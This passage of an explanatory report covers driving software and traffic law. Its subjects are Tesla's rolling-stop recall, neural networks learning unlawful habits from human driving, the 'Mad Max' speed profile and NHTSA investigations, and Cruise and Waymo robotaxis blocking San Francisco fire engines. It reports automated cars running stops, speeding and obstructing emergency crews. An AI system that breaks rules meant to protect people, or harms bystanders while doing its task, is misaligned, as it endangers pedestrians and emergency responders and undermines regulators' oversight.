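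More recent street counts show similar results. Streetsblog Chicago (2016) counted 39 of 61 drivers failing to stop fully in a video of one four-way stop. Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study*, from the summer of 2026, found that nearly half of drivers treated stop signs as yield signs. Bicycle Colorado campaigns for cyclists and ran the study with a traffic-camera company at sites where communities had raised safety concerns, so its figure may overstate the statewide rate.

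Tesla's feature was therefore close to normal human behaviour, though its top speed was at the fast end of the human range. *Strategy and safety at stop intersections in older adults* classified anything under 5 mph as a rolling stop and anything over it as no stop, so a Tesla at 5.6 mph would have counted as not stopping. Feest, who took his categories from a police training pamphlet, counted speeds up to 10 mph as rolling.

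It is harder to establish whether rolling stops cause crashes. *Analysis of motor-vehicle crashes at stop signs in four U.S. cities* (Retting, Weinstein and Solomon, 2004) put the number of police-reported crashes at US stop signs at nearly 700,000 a year and found stop-sign violations in about 70 percent of the crashes it examined. But a driver can violate a stop sign either by failing to stop or by stopping properly and then pulling out in front of someone. Kansas records for 1994 to 1996 separate the two better. Among 1,462 right-angle collisions at rural intersections, police listed failure to yield as a contributing factor in 42.1 percent and disregard of signs, signals or markings in only 8.8 percent.

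The best evidence for Musk's side comes from a 1981 study by John Mounce, who made 2,830 observations at 66 low-volume intersections and found no correlation between violation rates and accidents. This may be partly because drivers choose where to roll. Mounce found more violations where the main road was quiet and the view was clear, where a crash is unlikely anyway. Even if each roll added some risk, the correlation could still be near zero. The finding is reassuring about drivers who roll when they can see that the way is clear, a judgement Tesla's conditions tried to reproduce, but it doesn't cover software that wrongly classifies the way as clear.

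Lambert (2026) reported in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that a Model 3 with its driver assistance engaged ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man. Nothing shows that the car was performing a deliberate roll, so the crash is weak evidence about the feature that Tesla recalled.

### Owners without the feature

Some owners resented losing rolling stops. In interviews for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), one Tesla user said the car's full stops made driving "less natural". Another complained of a "huge traffic delay" and reported using the software less. This user described the car sitting at the sign for a long time. The arithmetic above suggests that stopping alone can't cause much delay, so the complaint was probably about the pause afterwards.

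A third said the car hesitated so long at busy intersections that it was often easier to take over. An owner who takes over and rolls through a stop manually isn't bound by any of Tesla's seven conditions, and may go faster than 5.6 mph. A handful of interviews is too few to show how often that happens, but any measure of the recall's safety benefit would have to count those rolls too.

### Teaching a network to stop

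In 2022 Tesla could remove the rolling stop by disabling a feature. After a much larger recall of the same software in February 2023 (Fortune, 2023), the company moved to a design with no such feature to disable. Version 12 of Full Self-Driving replaced hundreds of thousands of lines of code with a neural network trained on video of human driving. When Musk demonstrated it on a livestream in Palo Alto in August 2023, the car slowed at one stop sign and drove over the line without stopping, according to InsideEVs. The rolling stop had returned at least once, now as behaviour the network had learned.

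During the drive Musk remarked that barely 5 percent of people stop completely at stop signs. Ashok Elluswamy, who directed the Autopilot software, corrected the figure to 0.5 percent, which is lower than any of the roadside counts above. Tesla may have used a stricter measure, since a car's sensors can register a slow creep that an observer on the pavement would count as a stop. The figure may also be the share of drivers who stop completely at *all* stop signs, which is how Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports it. On that reading 0.5 percent would fit the other studies quite well, because a driver who stops fully at two signs in five has only about a 1 percent chance of doing so at five in a row.

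If only 0.5 percent of stops are full stops, a million recordings of drivers at stop signs would include 5,000 of them, and a network that imitated those drivers would learn to roll. To give full stops and rolls equal influence in training, engineers would have to weight each full stop 199 times as heavily as a roll. Musk said that Tesla had "artificially" trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it.

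Finding more recordings of full stops doesn't entirely solve the problem, because drivers mostly come to a full stop when other traffic makes them. A network trained on those recordings could learn to stop for traffic but still roll through the sign when the road is empty. Engineers need recordings of drivers who stopped at an empty intersection only because of the sign, and these are the rarest recordings of full stops.

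*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes ways to make up the shortage. The researchers took recorded street scenes and inserted an image of a stop sign where there was no usable one. Where the recorded driver had stopped completely for a real sign, they trained the network to copy that driver's path. They also built scenes in which the sign faced the cross street. For these, they trained the network on the recorded driver's path, with no braking for the sign, so that it would learn to ignore signs meant for other drivers.

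Tesla's choice of which drivers to imitate may have encouraged rolling stops. Musk told staff to train the network on what "a five-star Uber driver would do", according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach*, a summary of Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. Passengers give five stars for a smooth ride, and a gentle roll is smoother than a full stop. Former staff who labelled video for Tesla have described a similar aim. One told Business Insider that the idea was to "train it to drive like a human would", rather than like a robot that just follows rules, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs*. If those accounts are accurate, Tesla knew that its network would pick up unlawful habits and welcomed some of them, though it trained the network out of rolling stops under pressure.

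Tesla's *Article 39*, a web page about approval in Europe, still describes the company's network as imitating "high quality and safe driving from humans" and lists its handling of traffic rules among the "natural emergent properties" of that learning. By Musk's account, full stops did not emerge that way. According to Basenor's *FSD vs. Rolling Stops* (2026), a blog post from a seller of Tesla accessories, by August 2026 the software stopped fully and sometimes twice, once at the line and again further forward where it had a better view. Tesla's simpler Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control leaves the decision to proceed to the driver. In tests for *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025), the car stopped completely at the line and waited for the driver's permission to continue.

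### The Idaho stop

Legislators have occasionally changed the rule itself. Since 1982 Idaho has let cyclists treat a stop sign as a yield sign, which means they must slow down and give way but may ride through if nobody is coming. Elsewhere this is called the "Idaho stop". Washington state still required cyclists to stop completely when Silva (2015) studied them in Seattle in *Bicyclists’ Stopping Behaviors*, but it adopted a version of Idaho's rule in 2020.

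The Idaho stop is much the same manoeuvre as the one Tesla programmed, but Idaho's legislators changed the law in public for every cyclist in the state, and voters who disliked the result could press them to change it back. Tesla decided on its own to make an exception for its customers. Streetsblog Chicago defends the Idaho stop as harmless but calls the same behaviour dangerous in a fast, multi-ton vehicle with blind spots. At the same speed, an 1,800-kilogram car carries twenty times the energy of a cyclist and bicycle weighing 90 kilograms together.

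Highway authorities could give drivers a similar rule without changing the law, because they decide which signs to put up. At low-volume intersections, Mounce recommended no sign where the main road carries fewer than 2,000 vehicles a day and yield signs where it carries between 2,000 and 5,000. If a city followed that advice and replaced a stop sign with a yield sign, any car, including a Tesla, could legally roll through at 5 mph when the way was clear, and pedestrians could see from the sign that drivers no longer had to stop.

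## Tesla's faster driving profiles and the federal investigation

About a year after the rolling-stop recall, NHTSA asked Tesla to recall the same driver-assistance software again, this time partly over speed. The agency told Tesla on 25 January 2023 that it was concerned about how Full Self-Driving Beta behaved in four situations, and Tesla agreed to the recall on 7 February after several meetings. The recall covered all 362,758 cars that had the software or were about to receive it, nearly seven times as many as the rolling-stop recall.

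In its recall report, Tesla listed the four situations:

- The car drives through certain intersections on a "stale" yellow light, one that has been yellow for a while and will soon turn red.
- The car stands still only briefly at certain stop signs, particularly when nobody else is at the intersection.
- The car adjusts its speed poorly where the limit changes, because of the signs it has detected or because of the "speed offset", a setting the driver adjusts.
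- The car leaves a turn-only lane to carry on straight ahead.

Tesla described the stop-sign problem indirectly, as "the perceived duration of the vehicle's static position". NHTSA said the cars failed to come to a complete stop, according to *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* (Krisher, 2023). Tesla also wrote that its cars might infringe "local traffic laws or customs", wording that gives breaking the law the same weight as departing from custom.

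NHTSA's tests found an unreasonable risk to safety based on "insufficient adherence to traffic safety laws". In the rolling-stop recall, neither Tesla's report nor the agency's letter had mentioned state traffic law. NHTSA still had to show a risk, but it now treated lawbreaking as the source of that risk.

Tesla had conceded the point in 2022, but this time it said it was recalling the cars out of caution, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It said it knew of no injuries or deaths but had found 18 warranty claims that might be related. The earliest dated from May 2019, 17 months before any customer had FSD Beta, so at least that one was probably about something else. Musk complained that calling a software update a recall was "anachronistic and just flat wrong", as Krisher reported.

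### Speed offsets after the recall

NHTSA's description of the speed problem is hard to understand. According to the recall notice, which Krisher quotes, the software might not properly account for a driver who had set the car "to exceed posted speed limits". This could describe a driver who sets the car to go 10 mph over the limit on a 45 mph road and then reaches a town where the limit drops to 25 mph. If the software keeps the 10 mph margin, the car goes through town at 35 mph.

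Tesla promised an update to improve how its cars handled the four situations, but it did not promise to remove the offset, and later versions still had one. In October 2024 the company added a "Max Speed Offset" that let the software exceed the speed limit "to match the flow of traffic", according to Tesla North's *2024.32.30 Release Notes* (2024). Ten years earlier, Google had given the same reason for letting its cars exceed the limit. The October 2024 update also introduced three driving profiles: Chill, Standard and Hurry.

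*Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual, defined the offset as a percentage of the speed limit the car detected. A 20 percent offset allowed the car to go 30 mph on a 25 mph street and 78 mph on a 65 mph highway. Google's flat allowance of 10 mph would have allowed 35 and 75 mph. A percentage is therefore stricter on small streets, where more people are on foot, and looser on highways. With either kind of offset, an owner could work out in advance how fast the car might go, as long as the car read the signs correctly.

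### Mad Max

In October 2025 Tesla replaced the numerical speed offset with named driving profiles. Version 14 of Full Self-Driving introduced a cautious profile called Sloth, and an update about a week later added one called Mad Max, a name Tesla had used before, according to Electrek. Tesla's release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5* (2026), describe Mad Max as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY". According to the notes, the software chooses the car's speed based on the driver's profile, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic, and more assertive profiles have a higher maximum speed. The steering wheel's scroll wheel, which used to set the exact offset, now switches between profiles.

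Tesla did not say in those notes how far over the speed limit any profile would go, so owners had to find Mad Max's limits by driving. Tesla had listed seven conditions for the rolling stop, with speeds given to a tenth of a mile an hour, but only because it had to file a recall report.

One of them, writing for Teslarati about version 14.2.1, found that Hurry went 10 mph over the limit but not "even a single MPH faster", holding 65 in a 55 mph zone. Standard went 4 or 5 over. The writer complained that the profiles did not adapt enough to traffic. This is one driver's experience with one version, but such a sharp cutoff suggests a programmed exception rather than a learned habit. If the same margin applied on slower streets, Hurry would do 35 mph in a 25 mph zone.

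Other owners posted videos. Particle.news' *U.S. Auto Regulator Seeks Details on Tesla's 'Mad Max' FSD Mode*, a summary of press coverage, mentions cars driving 85 mph on highways with a 65 mph limit, and one driving 65 mph where the limit was 35. A car needs almost three and a half times as much distance to brake from 65 mph as from 35. Particle.news' *NHTSA Seeks Details From Tesla on Revived 'Mad Max' FSD Profile* adds that some cars in Mad Max rolled through stop signs. TeslaMagz, an enthusiast site, said that cars using the profile obeyed traffic laws and stopped fully at stop signs, but it also reported highway speeds of up to 85 mph, which is over the limit on almost every U.S. road.

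The clips are good evidence that the cars sped but poor evidence of why. A driver can press the accelerator while the software steers. The software may also misread the speed limit. A Belgian safety group found in September 2026 that it often does, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). A car going 85 in a 65 zone under Mad Max is probably doing what its owner and Tesla both wanted, but the software in a car going 65 in a 35 zone may well have missed a sign, which would be an error.

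Ashok Elluswamy, who by then headed Tesla's AI work, said the profile was for "when you're late to your flight, or to pick your kid from school", according to TeslaMagz. Unlike a rolling stop, high speed does save time. A 20-mile highway drive takes about 18.5 minutes at 65 mph and 14 at 85, but the car carries 71 percent more kinetic energy into any crash at the higher speed. Tesla's reason had little to do with safety, whereas Dolgov had defended Google's allowance as a way to lower the risk of a crash. California later allowed driverless cars to break traffic law only where safety required it, which would rule out speeding to catch a flight. That rule doesn't cover Tesla's customers, however, because their cars are Level 2 and the state treats the customers as the drivers.

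Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) reports that, since Tesla's 2025 holiday update, new cars and first-time users start in Sloth instead of Standard. It links the change to Chill and Standard, which could now also exceed the speed limit. In the 2026 manual, Tesla says that Sloth drives under the limit and that Standard drives at "normal speed", adjusted to the traffic, but does not describe any of the five profiles as driving at the limit. The car also keeps the last profile chosen, so a driver who picks Mad Max for one trip will start the next trip in it unless they change it.

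### "Fully responsible"

On 24 October 2025 NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather information about the Mad Max driving profile. The agency added that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle" and for obeying traffic law (Shepardson, 2025, *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode*). Tesla did not reply to Shepardson's questions. The week before, the company had reposted a customer's description of the profile weaving "through traffic at an incredible pace".

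Since the inquiry, NHTSA has apparently announced no finding, recall or separate investigation about the Mad Max profile, and Tesla still listed it in its release notes in March 2026.

There is a reasonable case for leaving this kind of speeding alone. Regulators have long accepted that ordinary cruise control will hold 85 mph in a 65 mph zone if the driver sets it to. A Tesla driver likewise chooses the faster profile. The speeding develops over several seconds, and the driver can see the speed on the screen and brake or switch to a slower profile at any moment.

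The comparison with cruise control is weak in one respect, though, because the driver of an ordinary car chooses the set speed. Tesla removed that choice in version 14 and later declined to restore it. Elluswamy called manual speed limits an "anti-pattern", a common but bad design, and said Tesla would rather train the software to learn what passengers like, according to 0dev's *Tesla confirms it will not restore user defined FSD maximum speed limits*. Owners quoted there found the profiles inconsistent between updates, with Standard sometimes too fast and Mad Max sometimes below the limit. Under Tesla's release notes, the driver is still "responsible for controlling the vehicle speed at all times". Drivers can do that with the pedals, but they can no longer set a maximum speed for the software. Tesla makes more of the decision when drivers can set the speed less precisely, and neither traffic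 law nor NHTSA's statement accounts for that.

### Investigation PE25012

When NHTSA commented on Mad Max, it had already been investigating Full Self-Driving for other traffic violations for two and a half weeks. The preliminary evaluation, PE25012, opened on 7 October 2025 and covers every Tesla equipped with the software, an estimated 2,882,566 cars. The agency started with 58 reports, of which 44 were complaints from the public and 14 were crash reports and news stories. Fourteen of the incidents were crashes. Ten incidents injured a total of 23 people, and nobody died.

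NHTSA said most of the reports fell into two groups. In the first, cars drove into intersections against a red light. The agency had 18 complaints, one news story and six crash reports of this kind, with four of the crash reports involving injuries. In the second, cars entered oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn onto a road the wrong way. NHTSA had 18 complaints, two news stories and two crash reports in this group. A smaller number of cars went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane marked for going straight, which is similar to one of the four faults covered by Tesla's 2023 recall. Some complaints described more than one kind of violation, so the counts overlap.

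Fifty-eight reports among 2.9 million cars is one for every 50,000, but that ratio is a poor measure of the danger. Many owners rarely turn the software on, and many who see it run a red light never tell the government. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla how many miles the cars had driven each month with the software engaged. It could use that figure and a fuller count of incidents to estimate the number of incidents per mile.

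Tesla's best defence is that a Level 2 driver is supposed to catch such mistakes. NHTSA anticipated this by asking whether some manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision" because they come without warning. Several of the cars that ran red lights had first come to a complete stop, which gives a driver good reason to relax. If the car then accelerates at 2 metres per second squared while the light is still red, a driver who is watching closely and brakes after a second and a half stops it about 3 metres further on, probably in the crosswalk, while one who takes three seconds stops it nearly 12 metres on, in the path of cross traffic.

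A swerve into the opposing lane leaves even less time. Two oncoming cars, each travelling at 45 mph, close the gap between them at about 40 metres per second. If they are 120 metres apart when the Tesla changes lanes, they will meet in three seconds, and an alert driver will need half of that to react. NHTSA had reports of lane changes like this that gave drivers little notice and little chance to intervene.

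If NHTSA can show that attentive drivers could not have prevented such violations, the driver's legal responsibility will not prevent the agency from finding the software defective. Tesla could respond with evidence that most drivers in the same position intervened in time. The agency's reports probably over-represent cases where supervision failed, because a driver who brakes and avoids a crash may never file a complaint. Tesla's logs would include many of the cases where the driver intervened in time.

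NHTSA sent Tesla its questions on 3 December 2025. By then the agency had 62 complaints, up from 44 two months earlier, along with 14 crash reports and four news stories. The rise in complaints may reflect publicity about the investigation as much as any change in how the cars drove. NHTSA asked whether Tesla thought an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash. It also asked for a description of each warning the car gives when it is about to do something that may be illegal. For each software change that might fix the problem, Tesla had to say whether it would file a recall and, if not, give its technical or legal grounds.

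### What the list leaves out

The letter defines the alleged defect as responding to "traffic signals, signs, and/or lane markings" in a way that may violate traffic law, or failing to warn the driver properly. It names red-light violations, wrong-way driving, improper lane use and violations at railway crossings as examples, but not speeding or rolling stops.

The definition, read literally, still covers both. Its four examples follow the word "including", which normally means that a list is not exhaustive, and stop signs and speed limit signs both count as signs. NHTSA had also said when it opened the investigation that it might consider other kinds of violations if it received evidence of them. The letter would not prevent the agency from asking Tesla about Mad Max under the same case number.

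NHTSA's detailed questions suggest that it did not plan to examine speeding. It asked Tesla what the software had perceived before each crash, specifying traffic signals, lane markings, and "lane-use and wrong way signs". It did not ask for the speed limit the car had detected or the driver's profile, both of which are needed to explain a case of speeding. The agency could not have overlooked the subject, since it had contacted Tesla about Mad Max nearly six weeks earlier.

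NHTSA more likely omitted speeding because it works largely from complaints than because it thinks speeding is safe. In 2023 it asked for a recall partly because the software exceeded speed limits. People complain to the government when the car does something they did not want, such as leaving a red light early, and an owner who has chosen Mad Max is unlikely to complain that the car is fast. Speeding also fits poorly with the argument about supervision, because the driver can see it coming. The same is mostly true of a slow roll through a stop sign.

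As a result, PE25012 mostly concerns violations that few competent drivers would commit. People speed and roll through stop signs every day, but they rarely stop at a red light and then enter the intersection before the light changes. Most of the incidents look like software failures, but the network could have learned some of them from human drivers, such as going straight from a turn-only lane to get past a queue. NHTSA has treated software failures as a possible defect in the car, but has so far answered questions about human-like violations by saying that the driver is responsible.

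### Four extensions

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. A week before the deadline it asked for more time, and NHTSA agreed, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Tesla said that it was also answering two other large requests from the agency, and that its search for reports of traffic violations had returned mostly unrelated records. It still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day. It estimated that it could process only ten actual incidents a week.

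Three more extensions followed. In February NHTSA gave Tesla until 9 March to hand over vehicle data and video. In early March it gave the company until 13 April to provide information about its tests and design changes, and noted an agreement that this material would be "specific to FSD (Supervised)". That appears to leave out the older versions that Tesla called FSD Beta, including those with the rolling stop and those it recalled in 2023. The agreement may therefore have deprived investigators of some useful history. On 20 March NHTSA extended the deadline for the crash-by-crash accounts in stages, the last of them on 17 April, almost three months after the original date.

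Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported in April that NHTSA and Tesla had met several times about the traffic violations. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed the investigation or moved it to an engineering analysis. The current stage would therefore have lasted 14 months, compared with the agency's target of eight.

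In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded a different investigation of Full Self-Driving, and some accounts of this give the impression that PE25012 has moved on. The upgraded investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and examines whether the software copes with glare, fog and other conditions that reduce visibility. NHTSA had linked it to nine crashes, one of them fatal. It spent 17 months as a preliminary evaluation, so the slow pace of PE25012 does not by itself show that NHTSA has lost interest.

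### Texting at the wheel

According to All Global News' *Tesla FSD Red Light & Lane Crossing Complaints Surge*, Musk wrote on X in December 2025, the month of NHTSA's letter, that the latest version of Full Self-Driving would let drivers text, depending on surrounding traffic. Texting while driving is illegal in most states, and NHTSA had not responded publicly when the article appeared.

Musk cannot make texting while driving legal. Tesla can only decide how soon its software warns or locks out a driver who looks away from the road. If Tesla relaxed that safeguard, a driver who texted would still be breaking the law and would get the ticket, whereas in the rolling stop the software itself carried out the illegal manoeuvre.

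Some drivers text anyway, and they may be safer with the software steering than without it. Light traffic also lowers the risk of a short glance down, but heavy traffic did not cause the problems in PE25012. If the car in the earlier example starts through a red light while its driver is reading a message, and the driver looks up and brakes after four seconds, it will travel about 20 metres, far enough to cross most of a large intersection. NHTSA's 2016 warning about foreseeable distraction covers texting, because the chief executive has publicly approved it.

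NHTSA had already asked Tesla how the car checks that drivers are paying attention and whether its alert thresholds change with the driving environment, which is more or less what Musk was describing. In its release notes from the following March, Tesla still told drivers to remain attentive and not to "become complacent", and an owner who relied on Musk's post instead would have had no defence in traffic court.

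### Speeding with nobody at the wheel

NHTSA's answer about Mad Max depends on a person being behind the wheel, but Tesla's Robotaxis, the cars in its paid ride service, have no one in the driver's seat. The service began in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Videos from the first days showed cars speeding, and NHTSA looked into their driving.

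By autumn 2026 Tesla was running Robotaxis in several cities, some still with safety monitors. In September it had added the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger who notices the car speeding can't use a pedal to slow it down.

On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that Robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones, stretches of road near a school where a lower limit applies at certain hours or while lights flash. Anyone may petition the agency to investigate a defect. On 9 October the agency opened a file, DP26010, to decide whether to investigate, and estimated the number of cars involved at about 1,000.

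The evidence is thin. NHTSA counted four incidents, none of them a crash. Three came from social media videos linked in the petition. The fourth is listed as a complaint to the agency, but it may be the petition itself, which NHTSA recorded under a complaint number. Three videos can show that cars were speeding in three places, but not how often Robotaxis speed or whether they do it more than the parents driving alongside them.

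The size of the fleet is also in doubt. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that in June volunteers tracking the service had counted only a few dozen active cars in Austin, Dallas and Houston. Lambert suspects that NHTSA's estimate includes cars that Tesla has registered in Texas but isn't using. If so, a handful of incidents would mean a much higher rate per active car than NHTSA's estimate implies.

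Even a small rate could matter near a school. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes hard can stop from 20 mph in about 10 metres. From 30 mph, it would still be going about 26 mph when it hit a child 10 metres away.

School zones are also difficult for software, because the car must read the sign and work out whether the lower limit is in force. Tesla's 2023 recall covered a similar problem with changing speed limits. If a Robotaxi does 26 mph in an active 20 mph zone, it may have mistaken the zone for an inactive one. It may also have detected the limit correctly but matched the speed of traffic, either because Tesla's engineers allowed that margin or because its network learned to do so. NHTSA would need Tesla's logs to tell which of these had happened.

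NHTSA already has the legal power to demand those logs. If it opened a full investigation, it would have to decide whether the speeding itself is an unreasonable risk, which it has not had to do for Mad Max. The case could not depend on whether a driver had time to step in. Federal rules give the agency 120 days from receiving a petition to grant or deny it, so this decision is due by about 21 January 2027. NHTSA does not appear to have announced one as of early December 2026.

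## Robotaxis that block fire engines and ambulances

A robotaxi can break the law by standing still as well as by speeding. California's Vehicle Code requires drivers to yield to an emergency vehicle with its lights and siren on by pulling over to the right, clear of any intersection, and stopping. It also bans driving over a fire hose and stopping within 15 feet of a fire station's driveway. *CPUC Status Conference* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), a set of slides that San Francisco officials showed at a state hearing, notes that a human driver who fails to yield pays $490 and gets a point on their licence.

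Cruise and Waymo broke these rules unintentionally, because they had built cars that stop when the software cannot determine the safest path. Stopping is usually sensible, but it can be illegal and dangerous in front of a fire engine.

### How a careful stop becomes an obstruction

The simplest case is a fire engine coming up from behind on a wide street. The robotaxi's cameras and microphones detect the lights and siren, and the car pulls over and stops. The car has more difficulty when the engine is parked across the lane, when hoses or caution tape cover the road, or when there is nowhere to pull over.

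On 25 April 2023 a San Francisco ladder truck answering an alarm turned into Roanoke Street, which has a single lane between two rows of parked cars. A driverless Waymo coming the other way stopped within 10 feet of the truck, according to the crew's report to the San Francisco Fire Department (2023).

The report doesn't cover what the Waymo's software was doing, but robotaxis generally respond to a blocked street in the same way. The planning software can't find an acceptable path because the truck fills the lane ahead, and the engineers may have prohibited or heavily penalised reversing, mounting the kerb or entering a private driveway. The car therefore stops. If it can't continue, it enters a minimal risk condition, a stable stop, usually with its hazard lights flashing. Ideally it would pull over first, but on a street like Roanoke it has to stop in the lane.

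The car then sends a request for remote assistance. After questioning seven companies, US senator Markey (2026) found that remote staff look at the car's camera images and answer a question or suggest a path, but generally don't drive it. The software still has to carry out the suggestion. On Roanoke Street, the officer told the remote worker to send the car into the driveway beside it. The worker replied "yes, I understand", but the car stayed where it was. As a last resort, a company sends someone to drive the car away. The crew didn't wait for that and backed out to take another street.

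Remote staff can also cause the stop. At the state hearing, Cruise said that about 17 percent of its retrievals of stuck cars began when remote staff ordered a minimal risk condition too early because they were too cautious. It attributed another 54 percent to product problems, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023).

In some cases, the emergency lights kept the car from moving. On 15 June 2023, a Waymo stopped on Interstate 280 when a fire engine approached with its lights on, and the crew switched them off so the car would drive on. Nine days later, another crew, nose to nose with a Waymo on a narrow street, turned off their lights to make things "less complicated" for it. The law requires drivers to get out of the way before stopping, but the cars seem to have followed only the requirement to stop.

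### What a person would do

A human driver on Roanoke Street would probably have reversed, or turned into the driveway when the officer pointed at it. Drivers elsewhere put two wheels on the kerb or edge past a red light to let a fire engine through. Some of these moves are illegal, but police rarely ticket anyone for them.

In a note on an incident in April 2022, a San Francisco fire officer imagined two self-driving cars side by side at a red light, neither of which would cross it to let through the fire engine behind them. The obstacle would be the software more than the law, because California has since 2018 let companies design driverless cars to break traffic law when necessary for safety, and letting a fire engine through would very likely qualify.

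The incident behind that note shows how quickly a person can solve such a problem. At about four in the morning, Engine 12 was on its way to a working fire when it came up behind a stopped rubbish truck. The crew would normally have driven around it, but a driverless Cruise car had stopped in the opposite lane, right beside the truck. The engine could not move until the rubbish truck's driver came running and moved the truck.

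People obstruct fire engines too. In March 2023, a ladder truck got stuck on Geary Street between two Cruise cars in the bus lane and several double-parked cars on the other side. The officer wrote that double parking was itself becoming a more common problem. But in other reports, crews described human drivers stopping when a firefighter signalled, while a robotaxi kept coming.

### The fire department's log

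SFist (2023) reported that the fire department had recorded 39 incidents by June 2023, and Mission Local (2023) counted 55 reports by 8 August, most of them written since May. Both companies were expanding at the time, but part of the rise came from better reporting. In late April, a senior officer who thought crews were leaving many incidents out told battalion chiefs to make sure incidents were reported.

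Many of the reports describe cars that stopped in the wrong place. On 5 June a Waymo blocked the door of Station 2 while Engine 2 was trying to leave for a medical call. Its passenger got out and walked away, and a flustered remote worker took more than two minutes to get the car to move. Two days later another Waymo blocked the same engine for more than eight minutes, and the crew could not answer a medical call. On 14 July a Cruise car stood where a ladder truck needed to park at an apartment building with flames coming out of the top floor. The crew waited 30 seconds, then set up on the far side of the street, where they could not raise the truck's main ladder.

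In other reports, the cars failed to stop when they should have. In January 2023 a Cruise car drove up to firefighters putting out a fire on a pavement and stopped on their hose. During a windstorm in March, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape on Clay Street, caught a fallen trolley wire on their roofs and dragged it uphill. Transit workers had already cut the power to the wire. In July a Cruise car narrowly missed a firefighter who was guiding a truck back into its station.

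These failures call for different remedies. Making the cars stop more readily might protect hoses and firefighters but would probably block more streets, while making them keep going more readily might block fewer streets but would risk harming hoses and firefighters. To fix both problems, the software has to get better at recognising an emergency scene and work out what the crew needs.

The reports are limited as evidence because officers wrote them without access to the companies' data, and many of the times are estimates. Several of the alarms were false or minor, so the delay made no difference. Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma said at the hearing that none of the incidents had caused an injury. But Nicholson and colleagues warned that a fire can double in size in one minute, and at that rate it would quadruple during a two-minute delay.

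The most serious accusation came a week after the hearing. On 14 August two Cruise cars stopped near the scene of a collision in which a pedestrian had been badly hurt. In a report, the fire department blamed the cars for delaying the ambulance, and the pedestrian died in hospital. Cruise said its video showed that one car had left promptly and that the ambulance had a clear lane past the other. Neither the report nor the video could show that the patient would have lived without a delay.

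### How often did the cars get stuck?

Cruise replied at the hearing that its cars were designed to stop where that was safest, as the state required. It had similarly told Fortune in January that cars sometimes "enter a fail state" because of an underlying safety design (Guzman (2023), in *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers*). The cars therefore stopped by design and obstructed others as a side effect, which Cruise knew about by the summer of 2023. City officials had written to the state in January about 92 unplanned stops reported through 911 calls in the last seven months of 2022, most of them involving Cruise.

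Cruise said it made 177 unplanned retrievals of stuck cars between 1 January and 18 July 2023, 26 of them with a passenger inside. That was about one every 11,500 miles, and the company said the rate had improved to one every 30,000 miles by June.

The count of 177 retrieved cars leaves out many of the incidents that firefighters complained about, because a car that blocks an engine for six minutes and then drives off on its own doesn't need to be retrieved. In May a driverless car kept Engine 36 from leaving its station until the crew gave up and backed in, and then the car drove away. Some of the 177 cars may also have got stuck without blocking anyone. The city had counted almost 600 incidents of all kinds since driverless service began, and thought this was probably a fraction of the real number.

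Even at the improved rate, a much larger fleet would have needed far more retrievals each day. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, had told investors in July that San Francisco had room for several thousand of the company's cars. If 3,000 cars each drove 100 miles a day, one retrieval per 30,000 miles would mean ten a day, compared with slightly less than one a day in the first half of 2023.

Cruise also told the commission that it had driven about ten times as many driverless miles in the city as all other companies combined. If so, Waymo had more reports per mile, since its cars appear in about a third of the fire department's reports. On the same figures, there was roughly one report for every 46,000 miles the two companies drove. An American who drives 13,500 miles a year would cover that distance in almost three and a half years, and few people delay a fire crew that often. The comparison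 is rough, because nobody seems to have counted how often human drivers do it, and San Francisco's streets are more crowded than most.

Cruise also defended its cars' overall safety, saying they had 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers in comparable conditions, and 73 percent fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. Preventing crashes could easily save more lives than blocking a few fire engines would take. But Cruise could block fewer engines without giving up the safer driving.

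Waymo pointed out that it had trained 2,500 emergency workers to deal with its cars, including more than 900 in San Francisco's police and fire departments. City officials replied that the training did not address the current problems and that separate courses for each company were a burden. Nicholson, the fire chief, told the commissioners that "it is not our job to babysit their vehicles".

That summer, a group of activists stopped robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Firefighters at Station 5 did the same in late July to hold a Cruise car in place until a company employee arrived. In a March 2023 poll by a road-safety group, 83 percent of US adults were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, according to Streetsblog California's *Advocates Call On Congress to Put the Brakes On Reckless Autonomous Vehicle*.

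### The vote to expand

The state DMV decided whether driverless cars could operate, and the California Public Utilities Commission decided whether they could carry paying passengers. Cruise already had the commission's permission to charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and in December 2022 it asked to charge throughout the city at any hour.

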